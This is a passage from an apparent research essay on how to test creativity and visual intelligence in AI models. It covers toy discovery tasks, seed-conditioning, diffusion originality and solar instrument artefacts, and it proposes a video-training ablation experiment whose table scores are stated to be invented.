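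- **Vision offers a path independent of language.** If models without text stopped improving while otherwise identical models with text carried on, vision might still be necessary for general intelligence, but it wouldn't be an independent route to it.

### Raghunathan's creativity test

Aditi Raghunathan of Carnegie Mellon University is interested in tasks with no single correct answer, such as designing an object or proposing several different plans for a robot. Her test requires each output to be coherent, meaning that it satisfies the task's constraints. The outputs must also differ from each other in structure, not just in colour or viewpoint, and be original compared with the training data. She would also like them to be useful.

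Her proposal builds on experiments with sequences of symbols. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, a group that included Raghunathan, designed four toy tasks in which a program can check all three properties:

- **Sibling discovery.** There are five parents with 500 children each. The model has to name two children and then the parent they share.
- **Triangle discovery.** In a network of 999 points, the model has to name three points that all connect to one another.
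- **Circle construction.** The model has to list the connections between nine points, in scrambled order, so that they join up into one circle.
- **Line construction.** This is the same, except that the points form a line.

The two discovery tasks imitate creativity that connects familiar things, as a pun links two unrelated words. The connections are not in the model's input, so they have to come from its memory. The construction tasks imitate the invention of new patterns under rules, such as writing a logic puzzle. A list with the same scrambling but different points counts as a repeat in these tasks, just as a detective story would if only the names had changed.

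The score for a set of outputs is

score = (number of different outputs that are coherent and not in the training data) / (total number of outputs)

Suppose parent P has children a, b, c and d, and parent Q has e, f, g and h. The training data contain (a, b, P), (c, d, P), (e, f, Q) and (g, h, Q). A model produces eight outputs. Two are copies from training, three pair children of different parents, two are (a, c, P), and one is (e, g, Q). Only (a, c, P) and (e, g, Q) count, once each, so the score is 2/8, or 25%. *Multiple Token Divergence* (2025) uses some of the same tasks and also reports validity, uniqueness and novelty separately, which makes it easier to see why a score is low.

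### Next-token and multi-token training

In sibling discovery, the easiest way to produce a triplet is to choose the parent first and then pick two of its children. This only requires knowing which parent each of the 2,500 children belongs to. But the parent comes last in the sequence, and in next-token training the model's input already includes both correct children when it predicts the parent. The model learns the easy task of looking up their shared parent and isn't trained to choose a parent in advance. It then has to learn which children can follow which, and the 50,000 training examples cover at most 4% of the roughly 1.25 million possible pairs.

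Nagarajan and colleagues compared next-token training with multi-token training, in which the model predicts the whole sequence without seeing the correct earlier tokens. They trained Gemma, a Google language model with 2 billion parameters, using a mixture of the two methods. It scored higher on all four tasks than with next-token training alone, and nearly five times higher on the discovery tasks. Low scores came mostly from copying the training data. A small diffusion model also scored up to five times higher than a next-token model of similar size. Multi-token training helped that smaller language model much less than it helped Gemma, or not at all.

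The researchers tested their explanation by putting the parent first in sibling discovery. Next-token training improved, as they expected, but still fell well short of multi-token training on the original order. The explanation is therefore probably right but incomplete. They expect the gap to shrink with enough training data, so the experiment shows that next-token training learns these tasks inefficiently, not that it can't learn them.

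In a second set of experiments, the researchers tested where to introduce randomness. Language models usually get variety by choosing each token partly at random. In seed-conditioning, the researchers instead put a string of ten random capital letters before each training example and gave the model new strings at test time. Different strings led to different valid outputs even when the model always chose its most likely next token. Without the strings, random sampling from Gemma scored almost zero because the model kept repeating itself. The string may let the model settle on one plan before it starts writing, but the researchers say they don't understand why the method works.

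### From symbols to pictures

These results apply less to image generators than they seem to. Most generators use diffusion, which already processes the whole picture together, and the starting noise serves much the same purpose as a seed. Seed-conditioning didn't help the diffusion model in the symbol experiments. The results are more relevant to visual models that predict one token at a time. Even for those models, the toy tasks only require new examples of a familiar pattern, which is a modest kind of invention. Multi-token training on news summaries made the larger models only slightly more varied.

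Diffusion doesn't guarantee originality. In theory, a network that removed noise perfectly for its training set would generate only copies of it. Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, trained several versions of a standard network on the same 1,000 photographs of faces and had them generate images from the same noise. The usual design, which shrinks the image three times, produced fairly realistic new faces. With four shrinking steps the network mostly copied its training photographs, and with two it produced badly distorted faces. The training set was tiny, but the experiment suggests that diffusion alone doesn't explain originality.

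The distorted faces also looked like no training photograph, so originality has to be judged together with coherence. A common way to check for copying is to find the closest training image to each generated one. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.850 for its generated pictures, compared with 0.890 for real photographs left out of training. This suggests that the model wasn't generally copying, but an average can hide a few exact copies, and a deformed picture might pass as an original one.

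Structural diversity is harder to measure. *What Shapes a Creative Machine Mind?* (2025) groups correct answers by similarity and counts the groups. With pictures, such a method might separate two chairs that differ only in color but group together two different folding mechanisms.

Writing designs as programs, as in Shangzhe Wu and Jiajun Wu's approach, would avoid some of this. Suppose a model designs 100 coat hooks. A simulator hangs a two-kilogram coat on each, and 60 hold it. Of these, 15 have the same arrangement of parts as a hook in the training data. The other 45 use only nine different arrangements, so the score is 9/100, or 9%. If only nine new arrangements existed, no model could score higher with 100 attempts, but one with ten attempts could score 90%. Models therefore need the same number of attempts for a fair comparison.

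Current image generators would probably do best at creativity that combines known things. *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation* (2025) gives the example of a creature that is part bee and part giraffe, and reports that generators still have difficulty exploring less familiar possibilities.

### Fouhey's problem of checking without ground truth

A simulator can check a coat hook, but David Fouhey works on scientific questions that have no known answer to check against. Solar physicists have only light to work with, often from one direction, and can't observe the past again. *Learning to Estimate Photospheric Vector Fields from Line-of-Sight Magnetograms* (2025) describes a network that estimates the Sun's full magnetic field from simpler measurements, including some made before NASA's Solar Dynamics Observatory (SDO) began observing.

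Without an answer key, scientists have to work out which patterns come from the Sun and which from the equipment. The four solar cycles that Fouhey mentions have these sources:

| Period | Source | Real? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Sound waves trapped inside the Sun | Yes |
| 11 years | The cycle of solar activity | Yes |
| 160 minutes | The Earth's atmosphere | No |
| 24 hours | The orbit of the SDO satellite | No |

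Agreement between instruments is weak evidence if they share a source of error. *The History of g-mode Quest* (Appourchaux and Pallé, 2013) describes how one group reported a 160-minute solar signal in 1976 from nine days of data. A second group confirmed it that year with a different kind of instrument, and others found it later. By 1986, researchers had proposed 13 explanations for what was driving it. But 160 minutes is exactly one ninth of a day, which pointed to the Earth's rotation. In 1989 researchers traced the signal to the way the atmosphere dims sunlight, and an instrument in space later found no sign of it.

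*Achieving Consistent Doppler Measurements from SDO/HMI Vector Field Inversions* (Schuck, Antiochos and colleagues, 2015) attributes the 24-hour signal to SDO's orbit, which changes the satellite's speed relative to the Sun by up to 3 kilometres a second in either direction each day. This shifts the wavelengths that reach the camera, which disturbs the magnetic field estimates.

In *Fast and Accurate Emulation of the SDO/HMI Stokes Inversion with Uncertainty Quantification*, Higgins, Fouhey and colleagues (2021) trained a network to reproduce those estimates much faster than the existing software. The network learned from individual images from 2015, with no information about their order. On a month of hourly images from 2016, its averages rose and fell over 24 hours almost exactly as the software's did. The rank correlation, where 1 means that two series always rise and fall together, was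 0.987 for the strength of the field and 0.995 for its tilt.

The network's job was to copy the software, and it did this well. A leaderboard would have rewarded it for copying the software's error too. Fouhey remarked that models reproduce both real and spurious signals, but this experiment directly supports only the claim about spurious ones. SDO's processing averages over 12 minutes, which removes most of the Sun's five-minute oscillation, and data from 2015 and 2016 cover too short a period to show its 11-year cycle.

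A second instrument can help if it has different faults. In *SynthIA*, Higgins, Fouhey and colleagues (2021) trained a network to turn SDO's data into the estimates that Hinode, a Japanese satellite with a more detailed view of the spectrum, would have given. The 24-hour oscillation became weaker. They also kept the training and test dates months apart, because regions of the Sun change slowly and a network could otherwise do well by memorizing how the same region looked a few days earlier. Tests of video models need a similar precaution when two clips come from the same recording.

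Fouhey currently has to remove spurious signals from the data before training, and he would like future models to separate them out. Researchers could test this by adding a false seven-hour cycle to one instrument's data and leaving the other's unchanged. They would score the model on how much of the false cycle it removed and how much of the real variation it kept. Because they added the cycle themselves, they would know the correct answer for that part of the problem, though not for the rest.

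### A design for tracing an ability to visual experience

None of the seven criteria covers where an ability came from. A language model with a camera and a robot arm could in principle meet them all, which would be excellent evidence of general intelligence but not of *visual* general intelligence. Researchers could rule out the other sources of an ability that Kataoka and colleagues list, such as the prompt and the size of the model, by training the same network several times and changing only the training data.

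Suppose the ability being tested is predicting how hinged objects move. The network could be a video model like V-JEPA, trained from random weights with no language model attached. Researchers would simulate hinged mechanisms that nobody has built. They would show the model the start of a clip and then two endings, one correct and one in which a part swings around the wrong axis. The model would get a clip right if its prediction was closer to the correct ending. The test needs no words, and guessing would score 50%.

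The researchers would train five versions, each with the same amount of data and computing power. The scores here are invented to show how to read the results.

| Version | Training data | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Full video | Ordinary video without captions or sound, and with any writing blurred | 80% |
| No hinges | The same kind of video without doors, laptops, scissors and similar objects | 74% |
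| Shuffled | The full video with the frames of each clip in random order | 61% |
| Patterns | Moving computer-generated patterns | 52% |
| Captions | The full video with captions | 82% |

Before the test, every version would get the same short practice on normal clips of objects without hinges. Otherwise the shuffled version might fail only because it had never seen frames in the right order.

With these scores, real footage would account for 28 of the 30 points above chance, since the version trained only on patterns gained two. Shuffling the frames would lower the score by 19 points, so most of the ability would depend on motion. Removing hinged objects would lower it by only six, which would suggest that the model had learned something more general than how doors look. Adding captions would raise it by two. If the version without hinged objects had scored 52% instead, the model would probably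 have needed direct examples of them.

The version trained on patterns is also a check on the test. If it scored 70%, something other than knowledge of hinges would be revealing the answer, such as a flaw in how the simulator draws the wrong ending.

Elbows and knees are hinges too, so a strict version of the second training set would have to leave out most people and animals. Simulated training video would solve this, because researchers would know exactly what each clip contained, but it would be a poor substitute for ordinary visual experience. Researchers could instead keep people in and accept a narrower conclusion about manufactured objects.

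Results could also vary by chance, as they did for the small language models that differed only in their random starting points, so each version would need perhaps five runs, or 25 in total. Every run would have to use the same network design, because a small change to the design made a large difference in Levine and Weiss's experiments.

A sixth comparison would give a language model trained only on text a written description of each mechanism and the positions of its parts. If it also scored 80%, video would be enough to teach the ability but not necessary. The same comparison would help test creativity. *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026) describes tasks for text-only models, such as fusing two concepts into one visual design. A vision-first system's designs would be evidence for the value of seeing only if the system could do something those models can't.

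A university could afford this experiment with small models. Researchers would have to repeat it with 10 and then 100 times as much video to find out whether the advantage of real footage grows with scale. The few companies that could pay for that have mostly built their video generators to follow written prompts and trained them with text from the start.
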